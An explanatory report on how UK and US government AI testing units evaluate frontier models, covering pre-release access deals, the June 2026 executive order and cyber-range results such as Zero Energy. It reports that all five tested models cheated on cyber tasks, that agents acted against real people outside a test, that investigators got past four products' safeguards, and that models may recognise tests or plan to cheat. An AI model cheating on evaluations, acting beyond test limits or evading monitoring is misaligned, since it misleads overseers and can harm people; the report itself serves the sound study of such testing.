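# Government testing of AI models: what a national evaluation unit can assess

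## What a government AI testing unit is, and how far it resembles an exam board

A government AI testing unit is a small technical body inside the state that runs experiments on frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose AI models, to find out what they can do and what harm they could help people cause. The companies that build the models also test them, but the government unit's testers do not answer to the developer, can draw on secret knowledge about weapons and hacking, and often get access to a model before the public does. The two main examples are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. By May 2024, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, Japan and Singapore already had their own institutes,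 and the EU's AI Office had a mandate to evaluate frontier models.

### Two units and their changes of name

The UK decided to set up an AI testing institute and not to legislate yet. Sunak (2023) announced the institute on 26 October 2023 in his *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. He argued that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it, and that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He also asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand, and offered a testing body inside government as the alternative to rushing into regulation. A week later the government turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute to test new models before and after release, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

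The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), describes the institute's mission as minimising surprise from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. Its three functions are to evaluate advanced systems, do basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and researchers. The paper also states that the institute would not be a regulator, designate any system as "safe", or be responsible for a company's decision to release a model.

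The American institute initially focused more on writing standards than the British one did. The Commerce Department announced it within days of the British institute. In *NIST to Launch AI Safety Institute*, MeriTalk listed its first tasks as helping to develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, developing standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and providing environments where researchers could study emerging risks.

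In 2025 both governments dropped the word "safety" from the names of their institutes. Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute on 14 February. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said its work would not change, but that is hard to accept, at least for bias. A year earlier, the institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) had described an experiment in which a language model recommended a diplomatic career to a teenager 93% of the time when the parents were affluent and 13% of the time when they were less affluent.

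On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. Its evaluations were to address "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). This gave the two units much the same list of dangers. CAISI is also concerned with how American AI compares with its rivals. Its tasks include assessing foreign systems, including for backdoors and other covert behaviour, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

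In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI", as Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a title given in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, and NIST now abbreviates it "CAISSI". NIST's staff page *Careers at CAISSI* describes a research unit that reports directly to NIST's director and is industry's main contact in the federal government for testing commercial models. The administration's AI Action Plan gave the unit seventeen tasks, from measurement science and voluntary standards to national security evaluations.

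The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* records that responsibility for AISI passed to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, when ministers broke up its former parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The move brought AISI closer to the prime minister. Its current mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

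Neither unit has gained the powers of a regulator. AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". CAISI's position is weaker still. No statute sets out its duties, and nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to heed its findings, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026).

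### What a result can be about

On 1 December 2026, Britain's AISI published results from Zero Energy, a cyber range, or simulated computer network where testers can safely let a model try attacks. It imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network's research domain in every attempt they completed.

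That finding concerns **capability**, which is what a model can do when testers set it up to perform as well as possible. AISI had the models' safeguards switched off to measure how skilled the models were at attacking a network.

**Propensity** is what a model tends to do unprompted. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI looked for cheating by five frontier models on cyber tasks and found that all five cheated. A high score for hacking would not have revealed the cheating.

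**Safeguards** are the refusal training, filters, monitoring and account controls that a developer puts in place to stop harmful use of a model. In its early work with the company Faculty AI, AISI found that users could break a language model's safeguards immediately with basic prompting. This finding was about the strength of the safeguards, which is separate from how capable the model is.

The three can vary independently, but press coverage often treats them as the same thing. A very capable model with strong safeguards may give a criminal less help than a weaker model with none.

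A score also measures a model together with its **scaffold**, the software that lets the model use tools and act over many steps. AISI noted that a better scaffold could have improved the Zero Energy results with no change to the models. Either the model or the scaffold may therefore cause a failure.

Last, a **test** produces a measurement, while a **threshold** is a level of capability, set in advance, that is meant to trigger a decision or a protection. For example, an executive order of June 2026 directs US agencies to build a classified benchmark of cyber ability and to determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The National Security Agency, not CAISI, decides which models have reached that level. AISI has no say over release, so it could not attach a comparable trigger to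 Zero Energy. Instead, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's technical authority on cyber security, followed with advice, urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

### The exam, part by part

People readily describe this work in terms of school. Sunak's remark about homework, which the government repeated in the press release that launched the institute, was about the need for independent marking. FedScoop, writing about a new chemistry benchmark in October 2026, called a benchmark "essentially a standardized test for AI", because every model answers the same questions and their scores can be compared. Neither comparison implies that a model is safe if it passes.

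The equivalent of the exam candidate is the model, usually with a scaffold around it. AISI said in 2024 that it lacked the capacity to test every released model, so it chose among them by estimated risk, using rough indicators such as the computing power used in training and how widely available the model would be. The version tested is often different from the one on sale. CAISI said in May 2026 that developers frequently supply it with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. This is useful because, when a model refuses to answer a question about nerve agents, testers can't tell whether it could have answered correctly.

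A testing unit's equivalent of a question paper takes several forms. AISI's 2024 account lists automated question sets; red-teaming, in which experts probe a model and try to break its safeguards; studies that compare people using a model with people using existing tools such as web search; and tasks for agents, which are models that plan and act with some independence. DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that FedScoop described, is an automated question set. Scale AI, an American company, built it under a partnership with CAISI. Its 600 questions cover chemistry that could be used for good or harm.

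A government AI testing unit most resembles an exam board in its secrecy. AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game them. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning that they do well on the familiar questions without being equally good at the subject. A leak may do more damage to an AI benchmark than to a school exam, where it spoils one sitting, because the benchmark can end up in training data and inflate the scores of future models.

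The equivalent of the exam room is the computing environment. In Zero Energy, each model started on a single machine with network access but no login details for the company's domain, and it faced automated defences but no human defenders. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, which gave them a better starting position than the designers had intended. Agents can also act outside the test environment. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI explained that it had paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after agents acted against real people, and that it was able to resume most of its testing by 1 October.

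Marking ranges from mechanical to debatable. Zero Energy took little judgement to mark. A model solved it by recovering the scrambled password of one administrator account, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In an earlier study with the security firm Trail of Bits, AISI relied on experts' opinions of how a language model's work on hacking tasks compared with that of specialists, and had no group of unaided people for comparison.

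The mark is harder to interpret. In a blog post quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI called the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models might have done better with more time or better tools. That is a reasonable claim about the models' ability, but not about the danger to a real company, which may have a security team watching its network. The NCSC's deputy technology chief warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

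The certificate hardly exists. AISI gives developers feedback, without any warranty that it is accurate, and publishes a selection of its results.

The examiners are mostly researchers and engineers, with specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. Both units also draw on outside expertise. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped AISI build Zero Energy, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture.

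### Where the comparison breaks down

An exam board has a syllabus that sets out what a candidate at a given level should know, and it can use years of earlier candidates' results to set the pass mark. The AI units have little of this. AISI recalled after its first year that there had been "no playbook" for such an institute, and in 2024 it wrote that its field had "virtually no established standards of best practice". That has changed only a little since. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, dated 24 November 2026, NIST was still asking for public comment on a draft about measuring uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it. AISI's October 2026 programme also refers to practices that could later inform formal standards.

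Without earlier candidates to go by, examiners also misjudge how hard their own tests are. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but a model solved it on first use. An exam board's embarrassment would be limited to one exam paper, whereas a testing unit's hardest test may stop being informative within weeks of being finished, and "the model passed our hardest test" has no fixed meaning from one year to the next.

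A pupil who wants a qualification must sit the exam on the board's date, but leading developers work with CAISI before release voluntarily. The June 2026 order, which foresees government access for up to 30 days before a model goes to other trusted partners, is also voluntary. The developer therefore has a large say in which version the testers see and how long they have with it. A unit can examine a publicly available model without the developer's help, but any warning then comes after release.

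Unlike a pupil who has passed an exam, an AI model may also be altered after it is tested. Its developer can train it further, give it new tools or change the safeguards around it. Testing is partly meant to prompt such changes, and CAISI says that its agreements support "voluntary product improvements". Engadget noted that the public versions of the Astra models have guardrails against cyberattacks which the tested versions lacked. The Zero Energy result is still useful to someone who wants to know what the model can do without those guardrails, or what a thief could do with it. It does not show what a paying customer can get the product to do, and even a test of the product in December would not establish what the version on sale in March can do.

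### Drug approval and crash tests

Two other comparisons make different assumptions about who must supply the evidence and what power the examiner has. The first is with drug regulation. Before the June order, some Trump administration officials publicly likened their planned oversight to an "FDA for AI". The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a drug company to show, usually through controlled trials, that a product is safe and effective enough for a stated use, and it can keep the product off the market if the evidence falls short.

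AISI and CAISI have neither a drug regulator's veto nor the evidence to support one. Lennett points out that the June order expressly rules out any mandatory licensing or preclearance. Even if a legislature granted the veto, the evidence would still be a problem. Unlike a drug, which is a fixed substance with a stated purpose, a general-purpose model has no single use against which to prove it safe. The UK government conceded at the outset that evaluations might not find the limits of a model's capabilities or assure anyone that safeguards work. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute argued that AISI's approach was failing to provide appropriate assurance of safety, but that statutory powers and testing in particular contexts of use, carried out with each sector's regulators, could remedy this. That would bring AI testing nearer to drug regulation, because AISI would have more power and would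 need to show only that a model is safe for a particular use.

Consumer crash testing is a closer comparison for AISI's work with cyber ranges. In a consumer rating programme, engineers drive a car into a barrier under set conditions, measure what happens to the dummies, and publish a score. They do not certify that the car is safe on every road, and a poor rating does not by itself take the car off sale, though legal minimum standards apply separately. AISI similarly runs a defined trial on a cyber range, measures the outcome, and draws a conclusion that stays close to the conditions of the trial.

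Crash testing is still an imperfect comparison. A person misusing a model can try one approach after another until something works, and a crash test involves no such search for weak points. Crash testers can also buy the production car from a dealer without the maker's cooperation, but anyone who wants to test a model before release needs the developer's cooperation. Car rating programmes get their influence from publishing results, and the AI units only partly control whether theirs are published. In June 2026, according to Transformer, the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

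## How testers get access to a model before release

A government can test an unreleased model only if the developer hands it over. The EU's AI Office has legal powers to compel access, but AISI and CAISI rely on consent. A developer that consents signs an agreement with the unit, delivers a version of the model, gives the unit some time to test it and hears what the unit found. The developer then releases the model, with or without changes.

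### From agreement to release

CAISI announced its first agreements with developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. These agreements covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated the first two agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities. A spokesperson described the new versions as "updated MOUs" in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. An MOU, or memorandum of understanding, usually records what two parties intend to do without legally binding them.

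By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. It did not say how many it carried out before release, so the figure is better evidence of its testing experience than of its ability to identify problems before release. Outsiders know little about the terms of access. *Trump adm to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models*, by Rozen, Acharya and Shakil, reports that details of the May agreements later disappeared from the Commerce Department's website.

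The developer then delivers a model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen questions and answers, and the developer can switch these off for the testers. Refusal training is part of the model itself, so the developer has to prepare another version to remove it. If the safeguards are only reduced, the model may therefore still refuse some of the testers' tasks.

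The May agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where government specialists can use questions that draw on secret knowledge of weapons or networks and so should not be entered into a company's ordinary service. CAISI's announcement does not give the length of the test period, so presumably CAISI and the developer decide this case by case. Experts from other agencies may take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists that CAISI convenes. The developer decides what to do about the findings and when to release the model.

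Developers also give AISI access voluntarily. It routinely tests the main developers' models before release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September 2026 that it had tested GPT-6 Astra in this way.

A model's release date has become harder to define. Anthropic, for example, made its Claude Mythos 5.1 model available only to a set of American organisations. Testing such a model before release means finishing before a few chosen customers get access, and the public may never get it.

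### The June 2026 order

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, created a second route into government testing. It gave a group of agencies 60 days to build the classified cyber benchmark, set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework for developers.

Under that framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered one. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners". The government also helps choose those partners, to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure such as banks and hospitals. Presumably the idea is to let defenders find and fix their weak points before attackers have the same model.

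The 30-day period came out of a dispute. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, makes the key decision after consulting other officials. Under a strict reading of the wording, the director sets the threshold, but it is unclear who applies it to a particular model. An analysis in the National Law Review (2026) and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) both interpret the wording as giving the director that second decision too. The Federation's paper objects that when an agency sets a standard and then judges models against it, there is nobody outside the agency to catch its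 errors.

The Federation proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they do not depend on developers' money. The agencies would keep the final say. The proposal answers the objection fairly well, though the Federation concedes that adding another assessor would take more time and resources. Delay is a serious problem in a voluntary scheme, because a company in a hurry can decline to take part.

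The order does not name CAISI, despite CAISI's evaluations. NIST has a consultative role through the secretary of commerce, and BGR notes that the secretary was a late addition to the consultations. The benchmark also covers only cyber ability. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not reach the order's threshold, even if CAISI's biologists were very worried about it.

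### A framework the public cannot read

According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said on 3 August that the framework had been complete by the deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents or say when companies would start using it. As Constantin (2026) pointed out in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, the framework is not classified, although the benchmarks and thresholds are, so secrecy law does not explain why the White House withheld it.

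Outsiders know the framework only through people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* of 4 August 2026 reported that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model, meaning one whose developer keeps the weights private, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art", and it excludes open models. Companies had seen a draft and sent back changes, but officials did not let them scan or photograph the final text at the August meeting, according to Axios' *Scoop* of 9 September 2026, so the companies have been working partly from memory.

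Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that some people in the industry feared firms left out of the briefings would not volunteer, because they would not know what they were volunteering for. In the same article, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the scheme a "de facto licensing regime". The order rules out a formal licence, but it is unclear whether companies feel free to refuse. A published text would help to settle that question.

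The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and there has been no sign of its publication since. The administration has been more open about a separate accord on company self-policing, which six technology firms signed in September. The signatories agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Those auditors will work for the companies, so the accord does not replace government testing.

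### What each level of access can support

The order does not define "access", and testers can have very different amounts of it. The minimum is the public interface, the same app or paid connection that customers use. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress, used this level of access in spring 2026 to covertly test Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. Its investigators used two of the platforms to plan a mass-casualty attack with an explosive device and the other two to plan an attack on the electrical grid. The tests triggered safeguards on all four, including refusals and account suspensions, but the investigators still obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

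That is good evidence that determined people could get past those products' safeguards at the time. GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to rank the four companies. The results also don't measure how much the models contributed, because the investigators drew on outside sources and their own experience as well. If all four platforms had refused throughout, GAO would have learned even less about the models' ability, and a more persistent user might still have got past the safeguards.

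An interface without safeguards, such as the one AISI had for Zero Energy, lets testers measure capability much more directly, though a failure may still be caused by the scaffold. To judge the commercial product's safeguards, testers also need the ordinary version and some assurance from the developer that the model they are testing is the one it will release.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it helps testers explain a result. Developers often show customers only a summary of this reasoning or hide it entirely. With the full text, a tester may discover that a model failed because it misread the instructions or because a tool was broken. The model may also remark that the task looks like a test, or plan to cheat. Such passages are useful evidence, but the written reasoning may be an incomplete or inaccurate record of the computation behind the answer,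 so a tester who finds nothing suspicious cannot conclude that the model has no hidden aim.

The deepest access includes the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and information about how the developer trained it. With the weights, testers can train out the model's refusals themselves and examine its internal activity while it works. With the training data, they can check whether it included their test questions. They can also use checkpoints, the copies a developer saves during training, to find out when an ability appeared. This access can support claims about causes that questioning the model through an interface could not settle, but not a general claim that the model is safe, because nobody can yet tell from a model's weights everything it might do.

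OpenAI has promised something close to this depth of access to four private organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, they will get checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with the engineers responsible, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo, for example, will use training data and records of flagged behaviour to judge whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.

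In its May announcement, CAISI mentions access to models with reduced safeguards, but not to weights or training data. If its agreements provide only the access mentioned there, private assessors working under terms set by OpenAI can examine more of a model than federal testers.

### What a short window rules out

The order sets a maximum of 30 days, and a developer may offer fewer. Automated tests fit easily into 30 days. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in five hours, according to Engadget, and a question set such as DualChem needs no human participants, so testers can run both many times.

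Testers usually don't have time to design a major new test before a model's release. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, for example. Testers therefore mostly have to use the tests that are ready when the model arrives. If the model has an unexpected ability, they can improvise a few tasks and report what they see, but they cannot build a proper trial of it in time.

Uplift studies are also hard to fit in, because researchers have to recruit participants, who may then need weeks to complete a task that involves laboratory work. A small study could have fit within the 90 days in the May draft, but the 14 days that some in industry wanted would have ruled out almost anything except tests prepared in advance.

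A short window also limits elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, time and computing budget. After two weeks, testers may still be learning how to get the best from the model, and a customer with a year to experiment may get more out of it.

If testers find a way around a safeguard on day 25, the developer has five days to fix it and the testers have almost no time to check the fix, unless the company chooses to postpone the release.

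All of this weakens negative findings much more than positive ones. A single successful attack on the second day of testing shows that the model can carry it out. Testers need a long and varied search that finds nothing before they can conclude that a model probably cannot do something. A unit that reports no cause for alarm should therefore also state how long it had and which version it tested.

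### The request to test in America first

Access can also depend on a third party. In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's summary. A senior official said that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose account appears in Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

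Business Standard described the request as a change of policy. That is hard to reconcile with the official's explanation, because AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Both accounts could be true if American agencies had already finished with Astra by then, but neither government has said so.

The model most clearly affected was Claude Mythos 5.1. De Zoete acknowledged in his September letter to the parliamentary committee that AISI had not had access to it. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes this to the American request, while Anthropic said the model was available only to certain US organisations. The US government had also barred Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, so the September request may not have been the only obstacle.

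The US government was formally asking only to test first, but the order of testing matters a good deal when the time before release is short. If American agencies used their full 30 days and the developer then released the model promptly, AISI would have little or no time for its own test. Any warning it gave British banks or hospitals would come when the model was already in use.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that American developers could again share models with AISI before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). LBC, also relying on the Telegraph, attributed the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. The White House had not confirmed the change when Reuters asked, and it remains unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. OpenAI, at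 least, seems to have kept cooperating, since AISI's December results came from two OpenAI models.

AISI lost access to one important model and regained its general position within weeks, though neither British law nor its own work had changed. De Zoete said its access rested on "trusted relationships". The episode showed that these include one with the US government, which can ask American companies to hold a model back.

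### Models that need no permission

None of this applies to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A testing unit can put the model on its own computers, remove the safeguards by further training, and take as long as it likes, all without telling the developer. It can also run the model on a classified network to keep its test questions secret. A foreign developer's refusal to cooperate matters much less when the weights are public. CAISI has evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

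A closed foreign model is harder to test. Testers can usually reach it only through the public interface, with its safeguards in place, and every question they ask passes through the developer's servers. If a unit used its best secret questions, it would reveal them to the developer, which could train its next model on the answers.

Even when testers can download a model's weights, they seldom have the training data or the developer's records, so they may struggle to tell whether the model learned a skill or memorised the test. Their findings also come after release, and once people have copied an open-weight model, nobody can recall it or add safeguards to every copy. Testing before release would therefore be more useful for these models than for closed ones, but the White House framework does not cover open-weight models.

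## Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks

A testing unit with access to a model can test its hacking ability more directly than most other dangerous skills. Testers build a computer system, let the model attack it and check automatically whether the attack worked. They don't need a laboratory or human volunteers, and they can repeat the test as often as time and money allow.

The simplest cyber tests are isolated puzzles. More ambitious tests use a cyber range, whose designers either plant a route to the target or try to build a secure network and leave the model to find a way in. AISI has used all of these, and during 2026 the leading models got through them much faster than AISI expected.

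### From puzzles to whole networks

Security specialists call the puzzles "capture the flag" challenges. The designer hides a short string of text, the flag, behind a deliberate weakness in a program, a website or an encryption scheme. Anyone who submits the right string has almost certainly found the weakness and used it, so a computer can mark the answers. AISI's hardest puzzles are at the level of human professionals.

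A high puzzle score is good evidence that a model understands many individual weaknesses and can exploit them in a confined setting. But unlike an intruder in a company's network, a contestant solving a puzzle knows that a weakness exists, that it is meant to be found, and roughly where it is.

A cyber range with a planted route tests whether a model can combine such skills. The designers build a small network with a chain of weaknesses, so that exploiting one gives the attacker what it needs to exploit the next. The model has to explore the network, keep track of what it has learned and recover from its mistakes, often for hours. Because the testers know the intended route, they know that the task is possible and can count how many steps a failed attempt completed before it stopped.

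In a range without a planted route, the model also has to find a way in that the designers don't know about. This is much closer to what an attacker faces at a carefully run company, but without a list of steps, testers can't easily give a failed attempt a partial mark. They also can't be sure that any route exists, so if every model fails, the models may be too weak or the network may have no way in.

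A model can do well on puzzles and badly on ranges partly because small failure rates compound over a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, a model succeeds at each step with probability p, and a single failure ends the attempt. The probability of finishing is then p^32. A model that succeeds at 90% of steps would finish about 3% of its attempts, and one that succeeds at 99% would finish about 72%. Real models can go back and try something else, so they should finish more often than this formula implies. Still, the calculation suggests how a modest improvement at individual steps can turn almost certain failure on a range into frequent success.

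In AISI's results from spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the expert puzzles and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 68.6%, according to gentic.news. But each model initially failed at least seven of its ten attempts at a cyber range whose network AISI describes as weakly defended.

Finding a way into a system is a different task when nobody has planted a route. Designers who plant weaknesses tend to choose known types, which a model trained on a lot of security writing may recognise. Without planted weaknesses, the model may have to form its own ideas about how to get in and test them. Completing a cyber range with a planted route is only weak evidence that a model can do this.

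Testers can also try a model on real software, where nobody planted the weaknesses. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, its own set of challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol had not identified, some of them in widely used software and mobile systems.

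One of the flaws was in a widely used database system. Irregular is reporting the flaws to the parties concerned and withholding the technical details. Any government unit that tests models on real software needs a similar procedure, because a capable enough model will find flaws that attackers could exploit.

### The Last Ones

AISI's range The Last Ones has a planted route of 32 steps through the network of a fictional company. AISI estimated that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. A model that completes The Last Ones can't necessarily do every hacking job that would take a person 20 hours, because the designers made sure that this one had a solution.

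In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model had succeeded in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Both figures are correct for "Claude Mythos Preview", so anyone who quotes one should say which checkpoint it describes.

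The increase from three successes to six could partly be luck, since each figure is based on only ten runs. Better evidence of improvement comes from Cooling Tower, an AISI range that imitates the kind of control system that runs industrial equipment. No earlier model had completed it, and the newer checkpoint did so in 3 of 10 runs.

The published figures for GPT-5.5 conflict. gentic.news gives 2 successes in 10 runs at The Last Ones, and the May article gives 3 in 10. Neither explains the difference. AISI may have run the model again or rescored one of the original runs. The later figure is probably the one to quote, but the choice matters little because, with so few runs, the confidence interval around either figure is wide. Neither is enough to establish whether GPT-5.5 was better or worse than the earlier Mythos checkpoint.

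The puzzle scores had been rising quickly too. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% on the expert puzzles, 19 percentage points below its successor, GPT-5.5. According to gentic.news, AISI thinks these cyber skills are emerging from general improvements in AI. If that is right, a developer trying to make a model better at ordinary programming may also make it better at hacking, so a testing unit can't limit its cyber tests to models built for security work.

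### How AISI built Zero Energy

After Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, is meant to test whether models can "autonomously discover and exploit an attack path" in a network where nobody intentionally planted one (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

SpecterOps, which helped AISI build the range, sells ready-made and custom-built ranges to organisations that test AI. Its *Cyber Ranges for AI* includes AISI's thanks for ranges that were "foundational" to AISI's earlier research on multi-step attacks. A testing unit needs people who understand language models and people who can build a convincing company network, and AISI evidently gets some of its network builders from outside.

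The network has three separate parts, for office work, for managing the company's computers and for research. TecnoAndroid's *GPT 6.2 Astra buca una rete protetta in 5 ore* explains that, because of this separation, an intruder who gains control of the office computers does not automatically gain control of the research systems. According to Help Net Security, the defences also included a dedicated workstation for administrators, protected internal traffic and security software on individual machines.

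The NCSC then reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. This review makes the phrase "no known attack path" more credible, because without it a sceptic could reasonably suspect that AISI had left an obvious hole by accident. But the review couldn't guarantee that the network had no route, and a design review can't by itself ensure that the engineers will build the network exactly as planned.

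AISI gave the models one objective, to recover an administrator's credential for the research systems, and no hints about how to do so. AISI did not test whether the models could then steal the research or damage the systems, though such a credential would in principle let an intruder read and alter confidential files.

The models worked without human help or internet access. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that AISI also monitored their actions separately to keep them within the limits of the test. This was a sensible precaution because the test gave capable models an incentive to attack computers, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that would normally make them refuse.

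### What the models did

GPT-6.2 Astra reached the objective in all 12 runs. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed, and an infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth. AISI says the problem had nothing to do with the model, and if so, leaving out that run is reasonable. Counting it as a failure would still give GPT-6 Astra 11 successes in 12 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt.

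| Range | Model | Results published | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
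| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

The models' methods also impressed AISI. They formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. Help Net Security reports that AISI had not seen this behaviour in any of its earlier ranges. This is some evidence that a range without a planted route measures a different ability from the older ones. AISI also thought the behaviour supported OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's risk framework.

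GPT-6.2 Astra was much more efficient than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released about two months earlier. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, down from 42.6 hours and $429, a drop of more than 60% in both time and cost. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while the slowest took nearly 59 hours. Help Net Security and Engadget both give the $168 as a median, though some news reports call it an average. Because run times varied so widely, the mean cost could be much higher.

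AISI based its cost estimates on OpenAI's prices of 17 November. TecnoAndroid notes that they exclude the cost of the computers that hosted the network and of the system that monitored the models, so they understate what the test cost AISI. The estimates are more useful for judging what such an attack would cost a criminal, who would not pay for the victim's network or for a monitor. But the criminal would need a version of the model without its safeguards.

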